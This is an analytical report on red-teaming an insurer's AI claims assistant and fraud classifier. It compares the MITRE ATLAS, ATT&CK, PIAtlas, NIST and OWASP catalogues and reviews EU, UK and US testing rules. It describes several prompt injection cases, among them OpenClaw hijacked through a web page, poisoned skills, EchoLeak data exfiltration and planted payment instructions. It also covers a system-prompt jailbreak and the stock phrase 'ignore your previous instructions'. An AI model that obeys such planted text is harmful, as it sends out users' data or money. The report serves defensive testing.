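ATLAS has grown quickly since 2025, mostly because of AI agents. According to MITRE, version 5.0.0, released in September 2025, had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. It included the first large group of agent techniques, developed by MITRE and Zenity, which cover reading and changing an agent's configuration, poisoning its memory, and using its tools to send data out. For the first update of 2026, Zenity contributed entries on stealing credentials through an agent's tools, poisoning the data those tools read, destroying data, and luring browsing agents into clicking or copying something harmful. Zenity sells security products for AI agents and benefits when a public catalogue lists the threats its products address. This may help explain why agents got so much of the attention, though it doesn't make the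 entries wrong.

Other companies have also contributed to ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter list 16 that took part in the Secure AI project, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and five banks. Since 2024 the project has helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. In May 2026 Cunningham and Dotter announced that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases. Version numbers now give the year and month, so 2026.07 is the July 2026 release.

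Published figures for the size of ATLAS conflict. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques for version 5.1.0 of November 2025 and mentions further additions in version 5.4.0. LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* gives the same 84 techniques, plus 56 sub-techniques, for version 5.4.0. At least one of the companies has probably matched a count to the wrong version.

Some writers also count techniques and sub-techniques together. Vectra AI says the autumn 2025 work with Zenity added 14 "techniques", whereas MITRE's notes for version 5.0.0 list seven techniques and eight sub-techniques.

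The latest total that can be confirmed is 16 tactics and 101 techniques, for the May 2026 release. It comes from AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived extract of MITRE's data file. The 101 must exclude sub-techniques, although the extract does not specify this. In the July file, the IDs up to AML.T0109 alone cover 95 techniques and 69 sub-techniques, and only two of those sub-techniques are newer than May, so a combined count for May would have been above 160.

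ATLAS grew from 66 techniques to 101 in eight months, so a test plan based on version 5.0.0 would have lacked at least a third of the techniques listed the following May. Technique names and ID numbers also change. AI Agent Tool Invocation was called LLM Plugin Compromise until September 2025, and Publish Poisoned Datasets was a separate technique in May 2026 but a sub-technique by July.

Fast releases have also let errors through. In the July file, the entry on stolen web session cookies refers readers to AML.T0103 for the theft itself, but AML.T0103 is Deploy AI Agent. MITRE labels the same entry as relevant only to Predictive AI, although the text is about chat histories and agents' control panels, so a tester who filters for Agentic AI won't see it. Two techniques for exploiting software flaws link to the same ATT&CK number, T1211. These errors can be serious if a script builds the test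 plan from the labels, but not if the tester reads the entries.

### The insurer's fears in ATLAS

The table gives the closest ATLAS entry for each main attack on the claims assistant and the fraud classifier, and that entry's maturity in July 2026.

| Attack | Closest ATLAS entry | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Email with instructions that the model follows | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Demonstrated |
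| Payment through the assistant's own tool | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Demonstrated |
| False statement that stays in the case notes | AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) | Demonstrated |
| False document in the policy store | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Demonstrated |
| Customer data sent out in a reply | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Realized |
| Photograph altered to pass the classifier | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Realized |
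| Doctored claims that end up in the training data | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Realized |
| Practice on a substitute classifier | Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005) | Demonstrated |
| Copying the classifier by querying it | Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) | Realized |
| Recovery of training data from a model | Invert AI Model (AML.T0024.001) | Feasible |
| Inputs that run up the computing bill | Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) | Feasible |

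ATLAS has an entry for every row, including those for which ATT&CK has none. It fits the photograph attacks well. MITRE's definition of Training Data Poisoning includes manipulating how an organisation collects its data, which covers the claimant who submits doctored photographs and waits for the insurer to add them to its training set. ATLAS also covers tampering before the photograph is taken, which testers would miss if they only edited image files. Under Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041), an attacker changes the scene from which the model's data is collected, and a fraudster might do that by sticking a printed pattern on a bumper.

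False facts in the policy store also count as RAG Poisoning, because MITRE's definition includes false or misleading information as well as instructions. A false claim in the case notes that an adjuster has approved the estimate falls under AI Agent Context Poisoning, which covers any manipulation of the context that an agent's model works from. But its two sub-techniques, Memory and Thread, are mostly about planted instructions, so testers who work only from those might never think to try a false claim.

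### What an ATLAS entry leaves open

An ATLAS entry for prompt injection records how the text arrives and, through the linked techniques, what the attacker gains, but not how the attacker wrote the text. MITRE divides evasion methods into sub-techniques but doesn't do the same for methods of writing an injection. The closest equivalent is a list of nine strategies in the description of LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), such as role-play, a gradual build-up over several messages, and a demand for output in a strict format. Because these strategies aren't sub-techniques, they have no cells in a coverage chart.

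A tester could therefore send the claims assistant one email containing "ignore your previous instructions", see the attack fail, and mark AML.T0051.001 as covered. Damianakis and Psounis offer a taxonomy, PIAtlas, aimed at this gap. They complain that ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists each divide prompt injection differently and agree on little except the split between direct and indirect. PIAtlas sorts injections only by how the attacker builds the text, regardless of its route or goal.

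Its six classes follow from six things that can affect whether a model acts on an instruction. The examples here are adapted to the insurer:

| What the attacker changes | An email to the claims assistant might |
|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Tell the model that earlier rules no longer apply |
| The apparent source | Imitate the format of the system prompt |
| How easily a filter can read it | Encode the payment request |
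| The reason to comply | Plead that the claimant is in hospital and needs the money today |
| The situation or role | Claim that this is a training exercise with play money |
| The form of the response | Ask for a reply that has to begin with "Approved" |

Testers need such a list partly because they cannot try every possible text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) allows about 10<sup>250</sup> different texts of 50 tokens. The insurer would probably learn more from one attempt from each class than from rewording one failed email twenty times, which explores very few of the possibilities.

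To compare PIAtlas with actual attacks, Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and labelled several thousand of them using a language model and human checks. Most attacks combined several techniques, but from only a few of the six classes. Widely used benchmarks for agents did not test parts of this range of attacks. In LLMail-Inject, a public competition where attackers could adapt, entrants favoured the classes that the benchmarks sampled least. This gives the insurer a reason to distrust a tester whose injection attempts all come from a standard set.

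Damianakis and Psounis describe the coverage of the six classes as a hypothesis that new attacks could refute. PIAtlas supplements one ATLAS technique but omits matters that ATLAS handles well, such as whether the text arrived by email and whether it led to a payment. It also excludes image alterations that contain no readable instruction, so it does not help with the classifier.

### The NIST taxonomy and the OWASP lists

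NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, is closer to a textbook than a catalogue of attacker behaviour. It treats predictive and generative systems separately and sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and control over the data or model. It also covers the research behind each attack and how well the known defences work.

That is most useful for the fraud classifier. Before testing it, the insurer has to decide whether to assume that the fraudster knows the type of model and ever sees a score, and how many photographs he can submit before somebody notices. ATLAS has entries for attacks with full access and with query access, but little guidance on choosing between them. NIST's taxonomy is a better basis for that decision. NIST published a new draft, SP 2400-102, in November 2026, so a plan that relies on the taxonomy should name the edition.

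The OWASP list for language-model applications is short enough for a board to read, and some of its entries cover more than attackers' actions. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025) includes injections that a user triggers by accident, with no attacker involved. The 2025 edition also has an entry called Excessive Agency, for applications that give a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires. The insurer's €500 payments without human approval might fall under this entry. ATLAS would cover that weakness only indirectly, through the technique an attacker used to exploit it.

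OWASP's separate list for agentic applications includes risks that arise when several agents work together, such as insecure messages between them and one agent's error spreading to the rest. The claims assistant is a single agent, so this list would add little now, but it would matter more if the insurer split the assistant's work among several agents, such as one to assess damage and another to pay. ATLAS also includes a related technique, LLM Prompt Self-Replication (AML.T0061), in which a prompt copies itself from one model to the next.

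The OWASP AI Exchange is a long online guide that includes the OWASP testing advice cited earlier. It connects threats to the controls that should stop them, which helps the insurer's developers decide what to do about the testers' findings. This is an advantage over ATLAS, which offers little on defending against prompt injection.

These lists classify jailbreaks differently, which matters to anyone combining them. OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the model disregards its safety rules entirely, while MITRE lists it as a separate technique. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak as an attack on the model's safety training and an injection as an override of an application's or user's instructions, though one text can do both. An email that gets the claims assistant to pay a false claim is an injection, but it needn't be a jailbreak, because safety training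 doesn't forbid paying claims. If a report mentions only jailbreak tests, the testers may not have checked whether an injection could trigger such a payment.

ATLAS alone is enough for giving AI attacks standard names and checking that a plan does not omit a whole class of them. It would also be enough for testing the fraud classifier by itself, if the insurer has already settled what the fraudster can see and submit. A test of the whole claims system also needs ATT&CK to cover the staff accounts, servers and payment service. Testing the claims assistant requires a second list, such as PIAtlas, for the wording of injections.

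## What an ATT&CK-only test can and cannot show

An ATT&CK-only test is a penetration test whose plan and report refer to ATT&CK or another general framework but not to an AI-specific catalogue. A clean report from such a test would give the insurer's board a fair amount of evidence about the servers, accounts and keys around the claims assistant. The amount of evidence about the language model would depend on whether the testers used the prompt-injection entries in version 20. The report would not show how the fraud classifier handles a doctored photograph.

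### From a clean report to a claim of resistance

Suppose the testers write that they tried a technique and it failed, and the board wants to conclude that the system resists that attack. Five things have to be true:

1. The technique was relevant, meaning that a real attacker could use it against this system and cause a loss the insurer cares about.
2. The testers attempted it.
3. They attempted it competently, with about as much skill and effort as a real attacker would use.
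4. It failed.
5. The failure will hold when somebody tries again later.

Each link in this chain depends on the ones before it, so doubt accumulates. A board that is 90% sure of each link, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only about 59% sure that all five hold (0.9<sup>5</sup>).

The choice of catalogue matters mostly when the testers find little or nothing. If a test email makes the assistant pay €400 to a stranger, the insurer has a problem whichever catalogue the testers used to plan the test.

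ATT&CK's entry rule makes it a good guide to which techniques are relevant to ordinary software. It has been somewhat useful in this way for the claims assistant only since version 20, and it still isn't for the fraud classifier.

ATT&CK labels can also leave it unclear whether anyone tried to attack the model. In March 2026, when ATT&CK had no entry for prompt injection, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) mapped an attack on the AI agent OpenClaw to ATT&CK and filed the delivery of the injection under Phishing (T1566). That was a sensible choice from the entries available, but in most penetration tests a coloured cell for T1566 means that testers emailed staff a link and counted who clicked. The insurer's board couldn't tell from the cell whether anyone had also emailed instructions to the model.

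A catalogue of techniques cannot establish that testers are competent. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by a manager of penetration testers, describes a chatbot whose only rule was never to reveal its system prompt. The team had tested it against a suite of known jailbreaks, and coverage looked fine. Two days after launch, a user extracted the prompt with a variation on role confusion that the suite didn't contain. Role confusion was a relevant technique, and the team had tried it and seen it fail, but only in the forms they already knew.

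A tester can easily recognise failure when a server rejects a password. Language models are harder to test, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that a success rate from one session may not be reproducible. They suggest running the test repeatedly to get a usable figure. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test that handled this well. The security company Forcepoint fixed its success criteria in advance, then put harmless emails and emails with hidden instructions through the same AI summariser. The hidden instructions took over the summariser every time. The summariser had no safeguards, so the result doesn't predict how the insurer's filtered assistant would behave, but the insurer's testers could copy the design.

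They would also have to record where each attempt failed. If the spam filter stopped the email, the model never received it. If the model requested the payment and the payment service rejected the request, the model is vulnerable, and the payment service prevented the loss.

A test result is weaker evidence of later security for a language model than for a closed network port, which stays closed until someone at the insurer opens it. The provider can update the model at any time, and attackers can easily reword a failed email. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem that one solves and moves on from. A test result therefore needs a date and a model version, and its value also depends on how many attempts the testers made and whether they adapted them.

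### The ordinary software around the model

The claims assistant is mostly ordinary software, and attackers who control that software don't need to trick the model. ATT&CK's general entries cover the usual ways to gain that control, so if competent testers try them and find nothing, that is real evidence that the assistant is protected against them.

Known attackers often take such routes. Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, collected 1,214 records of techniques used by 44 hacking groups, malware families and campaigns that had targeted healthcare. Twelve of the 44 used stolen or misused accounts. Rahi and colleagues argue that these attackers can reach hospitals' AI systems with the same techniques.

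Rahi and colleagues' method makes that conclusion hard to avoid. MITRE has published 33 cross-references between ATT&CK and ATLAS. The researchers matched the other techniques to ATLAS themselves, at the level of tactics, and then assigned all 333 techniques in their data to at least one part of a hospital's AI systems. Their records cover attacks on hospitals in general, so the study supports the modest point that someone with an administrator's password can probably reach the AI system too.

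Conventional testing is also the right way to check the controls around a model. NVISO points out that authentication, input validation, output filtering and rate limits behave predictably, so testers can check them as they would in any other program. For the insurer, the most important control is the payment service's check on each request. If the service pays only into the policyholder's registered account, an injected email cannot send money to a stranger, even after the provider changes the model. However, a policyholder could still use an injection to get his own false claim paid.

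### OpenClaw in both catalogues

OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps. It can browse the web, run commands and use add-ons called skills, which people share on a public registry. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four attacks on it. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) explains that the team mapped each attack to ATLAS to find "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Researchers carried out all four attacks, so none of the attacks would have met ATT&CK's rule on real-world use.

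The last of the four is HiddenLayer's exercise, in which a malicious web page turned OpenClaw into a remote-controlled tool. Oeltjenbruns's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection* breaks the attack into steps with ATLAS labels. The table lists the main steps, and its last two columns give a judgement about whether a tester working only from ATT&CK would have tried each one.

| Step | ATLAS entry | Before v20 | Since v20 |
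|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker puts hidden instructions and a script on a website with a plausible name | Stage Capabilities (AML.T0079), Masquerading (AML.T0074) | Yes | Yes |
| The user asks OpenClaw to summarise the site, and OpenClaw fetches it | Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078) | Only against a web browser | Yes, to deliver an injection |
| The model follows the hidden instructions | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | No | Yes (T1698) |
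| Text that imitates the model's own reasoning gets past its safety training | LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) | No | Only if the tester thinks of it |
| OpenClaw downloads and runs the script | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | The script, but not the agent's decision to run it (T1059) | The same, though an injection test may lead to it |
| The script adds instructions to a file that OpenClaw loads into its system prompt | Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | As an ordinary file change | As an ordinary file change |
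| New conversations start with the attacker's instructions in place | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Thread (AML.T0080.001) | No | Partly (T1698) |
| OpenClaw fetches further commands from the attacker's server and carries them out | AI Agent (AML.T0108) | As network traffic (T1071) | As network traffic (T1071) |

Before version 20, ATT&CK covered the beginning of this attack and parts of the end. A tester could have coloured several cells of the matrix by setting up a malicious website, running a script on the victim's computer and sending commands to it over the web, without getting OpenClaw to misbehave. The whole attack depends on the third step, for which ATT&CK had no entry. With version 20, testers have a reason to try that step, and if it works they will probably continue to the later ones.

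The other three attacks relied less on the model. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* reports that in the first, Jamieson O'Reilly used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the public. The pages showed the configuration file, which contained unencrypted keys and tokens for Anthropic's models, Telegram, Slack and Signal. He could also type prompts to the agent and, by MITRE's account, gained full control of the container it ran in. Any competent ATT&CK-only test would have looked for the exposed page and the stored credentials (T1552.001), and those credentials were enough to read the owner's private messages. The typed prompts were the only part of the attack without an ATT&CK entry before version 20.

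A third attack needed one click on a malicious link. The victim's browser then sent commands to OpenClaw's control service on the same computer, turned off user confirmation, and escaped the sandbox where OpenClaw ran commands. MITRE's summary of this attack includes no prompt injection. The underlying flaw (CVE-2026-25253) is a kind that web-application testers looked for long before language models.

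The remaining attack used a poisoned skill. The researcher hid a prompt in one of the skill's files, published the skill, and used a script to inflate its download count, which passed 4,000 within an hour and made the skill look trustworthy. According to PromptRiskDB, when someone used the skill with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code read the prompt and asked the user for permission to run a command. The user agreed because the web address in the command looked official. The command only contacted the researcher's server and did no harm. ATT&CK had entries for the tampered add-on (T1195) and the lookalike address, but none for the prompt.

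An ATT&CK-only test could have found the serious weakness in two of the four attacks, using any recent version of ATT&CK. The other two required the model to obey planted text, and a tester using a version before 20 would have had to think of that unaided. ATLAS would have helped more, because MITRE had added the first large group of agent techniques to it at least three months before the first of the four attacks.

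### EchoLeak

In June 2025, researchers disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Cohesity lists it among that year's confirmed exploits of products in use and calls it "zero-click", meaning the victim doesn't have to open or click anything. The attacker sent an email containing instructions. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email as background and followed the instructions. It put confidential data into a web address in its answer, and the victim's software sent the data out by loading that address. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers published it and said no customers had been affected.

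Before version 20, an ATT&CK-only plan would have included the first step of EchoLeak as phishing and the last as data leaving over the web. The phishing test would have been misleading, because such tests measure whether employees click and EchoLeak worked without a click. ATT&CK had no entry for the two steps in between, in which Copilot retrieved the email and obeyed it. Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) now covers them. In ATLAS, a tester could also have labelled the delivery of the email (AML.T0093) separately from the injection (AML.T0051), as Cohesity does for this kind of attack.

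The claims assistant has the same structure, since it reads strangers' emails, can look up private data and sends replies. EchoLeak is therefore a better model for the insurer's leak test than any of the OpenClaw attacks.

### Silence and labels

One view is that a report written without an AI-specific catalogue omits attacks on AI. The best support for this view is MITRE's OpenClaw investigation, which concludes that the most dangerous attacks on agent platforms may come less from low-level bugs than from abuse of trust, configuration and autonomy, where attackers use the product's own features against its owner. A tester looking for bugs can examine such a system carefully and find nothing wrong, and the board may then take a nearly full ATT&CK chart as a pass.

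This is right about what the models do with hostile input, but too strong about AI systems in general. An exposed control page or a stolen provider key is a weakness in an AI system, and ATT&CK includes techniques for finding both. The insurer should give an ATT&CK-only report full weight as evidence of who can reach its models and data, but no weight as evidence of what an email or a photograph can make the models do, unless the report describes such attempts.

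That last condition leads to a second view, that labels don't matter. A good tester who sees an inbox feeding a language model will send instructions to that inbox, whatever the plan says. People who had only ATT&CK to work with did recognise injections. Tech Jack Solutions filed one under phishing, and Trellix's ATT&CK mapping of attacks on OpenClaw included emails and documents written to hijack the agent. The evidence is the record of what the testers sent and what happened, so a report that contains thirty test emails and their results is better evidence than an ATLAS chart with no details.

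All of that is true, but it depends on the tester's initiative and on a reader who goes through the details. If the contract defines the work as a list of ATT&CK techniques, a tester with two weeks has to drop something on the list to try injections, and nobody reading the summary will notice if he doesn't try them. Next year's testers will also struggle to repeat an attack that this year's testers filed under phishing. A missing ATLAS label is therefore a reason for the insurer to ask what the testers tried, and a good answer is enough to resolve the concern.

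### Keeping to attacks seen in the wild

People who run threat-led tests have a different objection to AI catalogues. Testers have little time, and researchers invent far more attacks on AI than criminals use. Even attackers who let AI run their intrusions rely mostly on stolen passwords and unpatched servers. ATT&CK's entry rule excludes speculative techniques, and since version 20 ATT&CK has included prompt injection. On this view, a tester who spends three days computing invisible changes to photographs to fool a model is neglecting much more likely attacks.

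Data on prompt injection in the wild partly support this view. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2–3 billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of injections. It then had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and people checked the results. Many matches were articles about prompt injection. Most of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems summarise a page in a certain way or leave it alone. A small number tried to steal data or delete files, and these were crude. Google found few signs of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

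The 32% rise in malicious injections over three months comes from this search. That is fast growth, but Google gave no count, so the total may still be small.

Forcepoint found ten injections on live websites at about the same time. As Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes them, five were mild. Two tried to stop an AI from discussing the page, two promoted the site or its author, and one was apparently a test of whether injections work. The other five had more serious aims:

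- stealing a secret key
- sending an agent to a website's administration page
- deleting files
- paying a fixed $5,000 through PayPal
- steering a payment to a donation link

Sewani infers from the exact amount and detailed steps in the PayPal case that its author meant it for immediate use. He may be right, but someone writing a demonstration would include the same details. He also sees the wording shared by several sites as a sign of organised tools, whereas Google saw mostly individuals experimenting. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two studies and notes that neither found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Neither study showed that an injection had worked on anyone.

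The finding that attackers are unsophisticated comes partly from the search method. Both companies looked for stock phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, so an attacker who avoids them won't appear in the results. Google acknowledges that it may have missed unusual wording and that its archive leaves out most social media. Neither study covered email, which is how an outsider would reach the claims assistant.

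One real case is close to the insurer's situation. *Fooling AI Agents*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that the team reported in December 2025. The page contained hidden instructions for any AI system reviewing advertisements to approve it. The fraudster was trying to get past an automated check for money, as a dishonest claimant would. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this has worked on a real advertisement checker. Unit 42 also counted 22 techniques for building injections across the pages it found, so attackers' methods vary more than the stock phrases suggest.

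These data support testing stolen passwords before prompt injection when there isn't time for both, but they are a poor reason to leave injection out. Anyone who follows ATT&CK's own standard has had to include it since October 2026.

ATT&CK does not list every technique used in real attacks, which is the larger problem for the threat-led view. For example, version 20 has no technique for the face-recognition fraud against a tax authority, which was a real crime. A threat-led test of the fraud classifier would have to take its evidence from outside ATT&CK.

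Test results also must stay useful until the next test, often a year later, and attackers can adopt a new method sooner than that. After the researcher's harmless OpenClaw skill in January 2026, criminals uploaded malicious ones in bulk. SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills* reports 1,184. Many tricked the user, rather than the model, into running a command. eSecurity Planet's *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* reports that others quietly sent out credentials from OpenClaw's configuration files, the same weak point that O'Reilly had found on the exposed control pages.

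Security researchers are also finding more working prompt injections. NVISO cites figures from HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for reporting flaws, showing that valid reports of prompt injection rose by 540% in 2025. Some of that growth must come from companies newly inviting such reports, so it is weak evidence about criminal activity, but it suggests that working attacks are not hard to find.

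Testing time also matters to the insurer. A tester needs perhaps a day to send the claims assistant a first set of injected emails, and an attacker who succeeds can repeat the attack on every small claim. For the classifier, the threat-led view is right that testers can leave computed patterns until they have tried simple edits.

### Lists as evidence

The most sceptical view is that a list of techniques from any catalogue, including ATLAS, is weak evidence. One reason is that two testers can both report "prompt injection" after running tests that have almost nothing in common. Lu (2026), in *Updating HiddenLayer’s APE Taxonomy*, complains that the term has come to describe how an attack arrives, what it does, what the attacker wants, what damage results and the method used, all at once.

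Even MITRE's labels can be misleading. In PromptRiskDB's copies of two OpenClaw case studies, the Direct and Indirect labels appear to be swapped, at least by the definitions used here. The prompts O'Reilly typed into the control page are labeled Indirect, and the prompt hidden in a skill's file is labeled Direct.

Counting techniques doesn't help much either, as the espionage campaign in Anthropic's study showed. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, where Sundar directs research, found a similar problem in a case study of 144 rules for detecting attacks on Windows. The ATT&CK labels alone did not show how thorough or how good the detection was. Labels are probably an even worse measure of how hard someone tried to fool a language model, because with detection, defenders can at least inspect the rules.

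This view is largely correct about resistance. A list can show at most that the testers considered a technique and, if they are honest, attempted it. Establishing the remaining links of the chain requires a description of the attempts. A list is much more useful for finding omissions. If the plan is based on ATLAS and Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) has no result, the insurer knows that nobody attacked the classifier. A list based on ATT&CK could not have shown that.

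### What each kind of report supports

The table assumes that the testers were competent and recorded what they tried, with dates, model versions and results. Without that record, the insurer can only claim that the testers considered the techniques on the list.

| The report uses | The insurer may claim | The insurer may not claim |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK before version 20, or version 20 without its AI entries | With the access and time stated, testers could not reach the models' files, data and keys or the payment service by the conventional techniques they tried | Anything about how either model responds to hostile emails, documents or photographs |
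| ATT&CK version 20, including its prompt-injection entries | The same, and that the kinds of injection described failed, or succeeded at a stated rate, against a stated version of the assistant | Resistance to false statements that contain no instructions, or anything about doctored photographs, poisoning through submitted claims, or copying the classifier |
| ATLAS together with ATT&CK | The same, and equivalent results for the classifier, the case notes and the policy store, for each technique the testers attempted | Resistance to methods nobody tried, to attackers with much more time, or after a change of model |

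A report that uses ATLAS alone would support the claims about the models but leave much of the first row open.

The report before the board, with no serious findings and a mostly full ATT&CK chart, belongs in the first row unless the testers can produce the emails they sent to the assistant and its replies.

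## What laws, regulators and testing schemes require

The rules on penetration testing cover who may test, how long the test lasts and what the report contains. Some refer testers to ATT&CK, but none of the main ones requires an attack on an AI model. An insurer could therefore satisfy most of these rules by showing its regulator a clean report from a test based only on ATT&CK. A second group of texts, on the security of AI systems, names attacks on AI models but rarely calls for a penetration test.

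### General rules on penetration testing

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, still requires testers to follow the NIST guide by Scarfone and colleagues. That guide dates from 2008, five years before MITRE wrote its first list of attack techniques. It doesn't refer to any catalogue of attack techniques or cover attacks against AI.

Version 3.0 of FedRAMP's guidance (2022) lists the 14 enterprise tactics that ATT&CK had at the time and sets the goal of attaining all of them in a test. FedRAMP concedes that this isn't feasible for every cloud service, so it lets assessors choose the tactics and says they should explain their choice. A list of tactics is a loose requirement, because testers can attain Initial Access with a stolen password and Execution with an ordinary script. The list is also out of date, because it still includes Defense Evasion, which MITRE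 split up in version 19 of ATT&CK.

FedRAMP's guidance has six mandatory attack vectors, including attempts by one cloud customer to reach another's data. The test plan must address each vector or explain why it doesn't apply. None is an attack on a model. The closest is a phishing campaign against the cloud provider's administrators, which FedRAMP intends "to test user compliance, not email security". The provider has to let the test emails through its filters unaltered, and the assessors count clicks and submitted passwords, so the campaign doesn't test an AI assistant that reads the same mail.

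FedRAMP (2024) adds red-team exercises to its requirements in a draft of version 4.0. Synack, which sells penetration tests, describes a broader move from one named annual test to continuous vulnerability evaluation, which the cloud provider validates once a year.

PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, applies by contract to companies that store, process or transmit card data. Under Requirement 11.4 of version 4.0.1, these companies must have internal and external penetration tests done at least once a year and after significant changes. Testers must use an industry-accepted approach, but the standard doesn't prescribe a catalogue of attack techniques.

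Two parts of PCI DSS could cover attacks on AI. The penetration testing method must take account of threats and vulnerabilities from the past 12 months, which in late 2026 almost certainly include prompt injection. The application tests must also cover a broad class of injection flaws. This requirement was written with SQL injection and similar attacks in mind, but its wording is wide enough to include prompt injection. Both readings apply only if the AI system can affect card data and the tester or assessor chooses to adopt them.

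### Threat-led tests at financial firms

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on IT risk in finance, requires large or important firms to undergo threat-led tests. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190*, which became law in July 2025, sets the rules for these tests. It requires at least three scenarios, at least 12 weeks of active testing on live systems, and a report on the techniques the testers used, both successful and unsuccessful. It does not name ATT&CK or any other catalogue of techniques.

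The regulation doesn't mention attacks on AI either. Its recitals describe exploitation as compromising the firm's servers and networks and manipulating its staff through social engineering. A language model that reads customers' emails doesn't fit this description well, because it runs on a server but an attacker can manipulate it with written text, much as they would manipulate staff.

Firms may use TIBER-EU to meet these requirements. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) says each scenario's techniques should be "in line with the MITRE ATT&CK Framework", and its *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) says the same about the summary of the attack scenarios. Neither document names an attack on AI. But ATT&CK has changed since the ECB published them in January 2025, and a plan in line with version 20 can now include prompt injection under its own identifier.

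Attacks that ATT&CK still lacks can be included in a DORA test in two ways. The regulation allows one of the selected scenarios to rest on a "forward-looking and potentially fictive threat". The ECB's guidance has a similar provision, Scenario X, which lets testers use techniques that nobody has seen yet but that they expect in future. The insurer could use it to test computed changes to photographs.

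However, the insurer may not need an exception for the photographs, because a threat-led scenario requires intelligence about a plausible attacker, not an ATT&CK number. A threat intelligence provider could base an ordinary scenario on the face-recognition fraud against a tax authority and keep the single forward-looking scenario for a less proven attack.

The UK equivalent is CBEST, which the Bank of England runs with other UK financial regulators. According to the Bank's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a firm undergoes a CBEST assessment when the regulators request it, when the firm volunteers and the regulators agree, or after an incident. Its *CBEST Implementation Guide* mentions ATT&CK and the Cyber Kill Chain, an older model of the stages of an attack, only as examples of established frameworks, so testers could use ATLAS without asking for an exception.

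CBEST is stricter about evidence, because its scenarios are based on real attackers' methods and its guide gives priority to "what is probable rather than theoretically possible". A scenario is therefore more likely to involve a stolen password than a photograph altered to fool an AI model. However, the guide requires a success criterion for each step of the attack plan, and tests of language models need such criteria.

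In practice, CBEST tests have focused on conventional weaknesses. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments of banks, insurers and other firms, and maps the results to ATT&CK for the first time. Testers got into firms' networks and moved through them by exploiting unpatched systems, weak or exposed passwords, poor network separation, and helpdesks that failed to check callers' identities. The summary notes that firms increasingly rely on AI, but its account of attacks describes AI as a tool that capable attackers use. These results support the view that conventional testing should come first. They can't show that the firms' AI models were safe, because the summary reports no attempts to attack those models.

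### Rules on the security of AI systems

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring that models resist attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their security measures must address poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

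This list includes evasion and poisoning but does not mention prompt injection, though an injected email is arguably an input designed to make the model err. Version 20 of ATT&CK added almost the reverse, so a test that used every AI entry in ATT&CK could leave out most of the attacks that Article 15 names.

The Act originally applied these duties to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses listed in Annex III. The Act's current consolidated text gives the applicable date for use in contracts. Article 15 doesn't prescribe a penetration test. The system's supplier has to keep technical documentation, including its security measures and signed, dated test reports. For most Annex III uses, the supplier assesses its own compliance.

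The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies to companies that develop these models. Its security commitments cover only the most capable models, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk, and mainly aim to prevent outsiders or insiders from stealing the model's parameters. Under a separate commitment, safety measures should withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning meant to remove them. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act itself places binding security duties on the developers of these most capable models.

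A provider that keeps all these commitments has protected its model against theft and some kinds of dangerous misuse, but a customer's email might still be able to trigger a payment through the insurer's own software.

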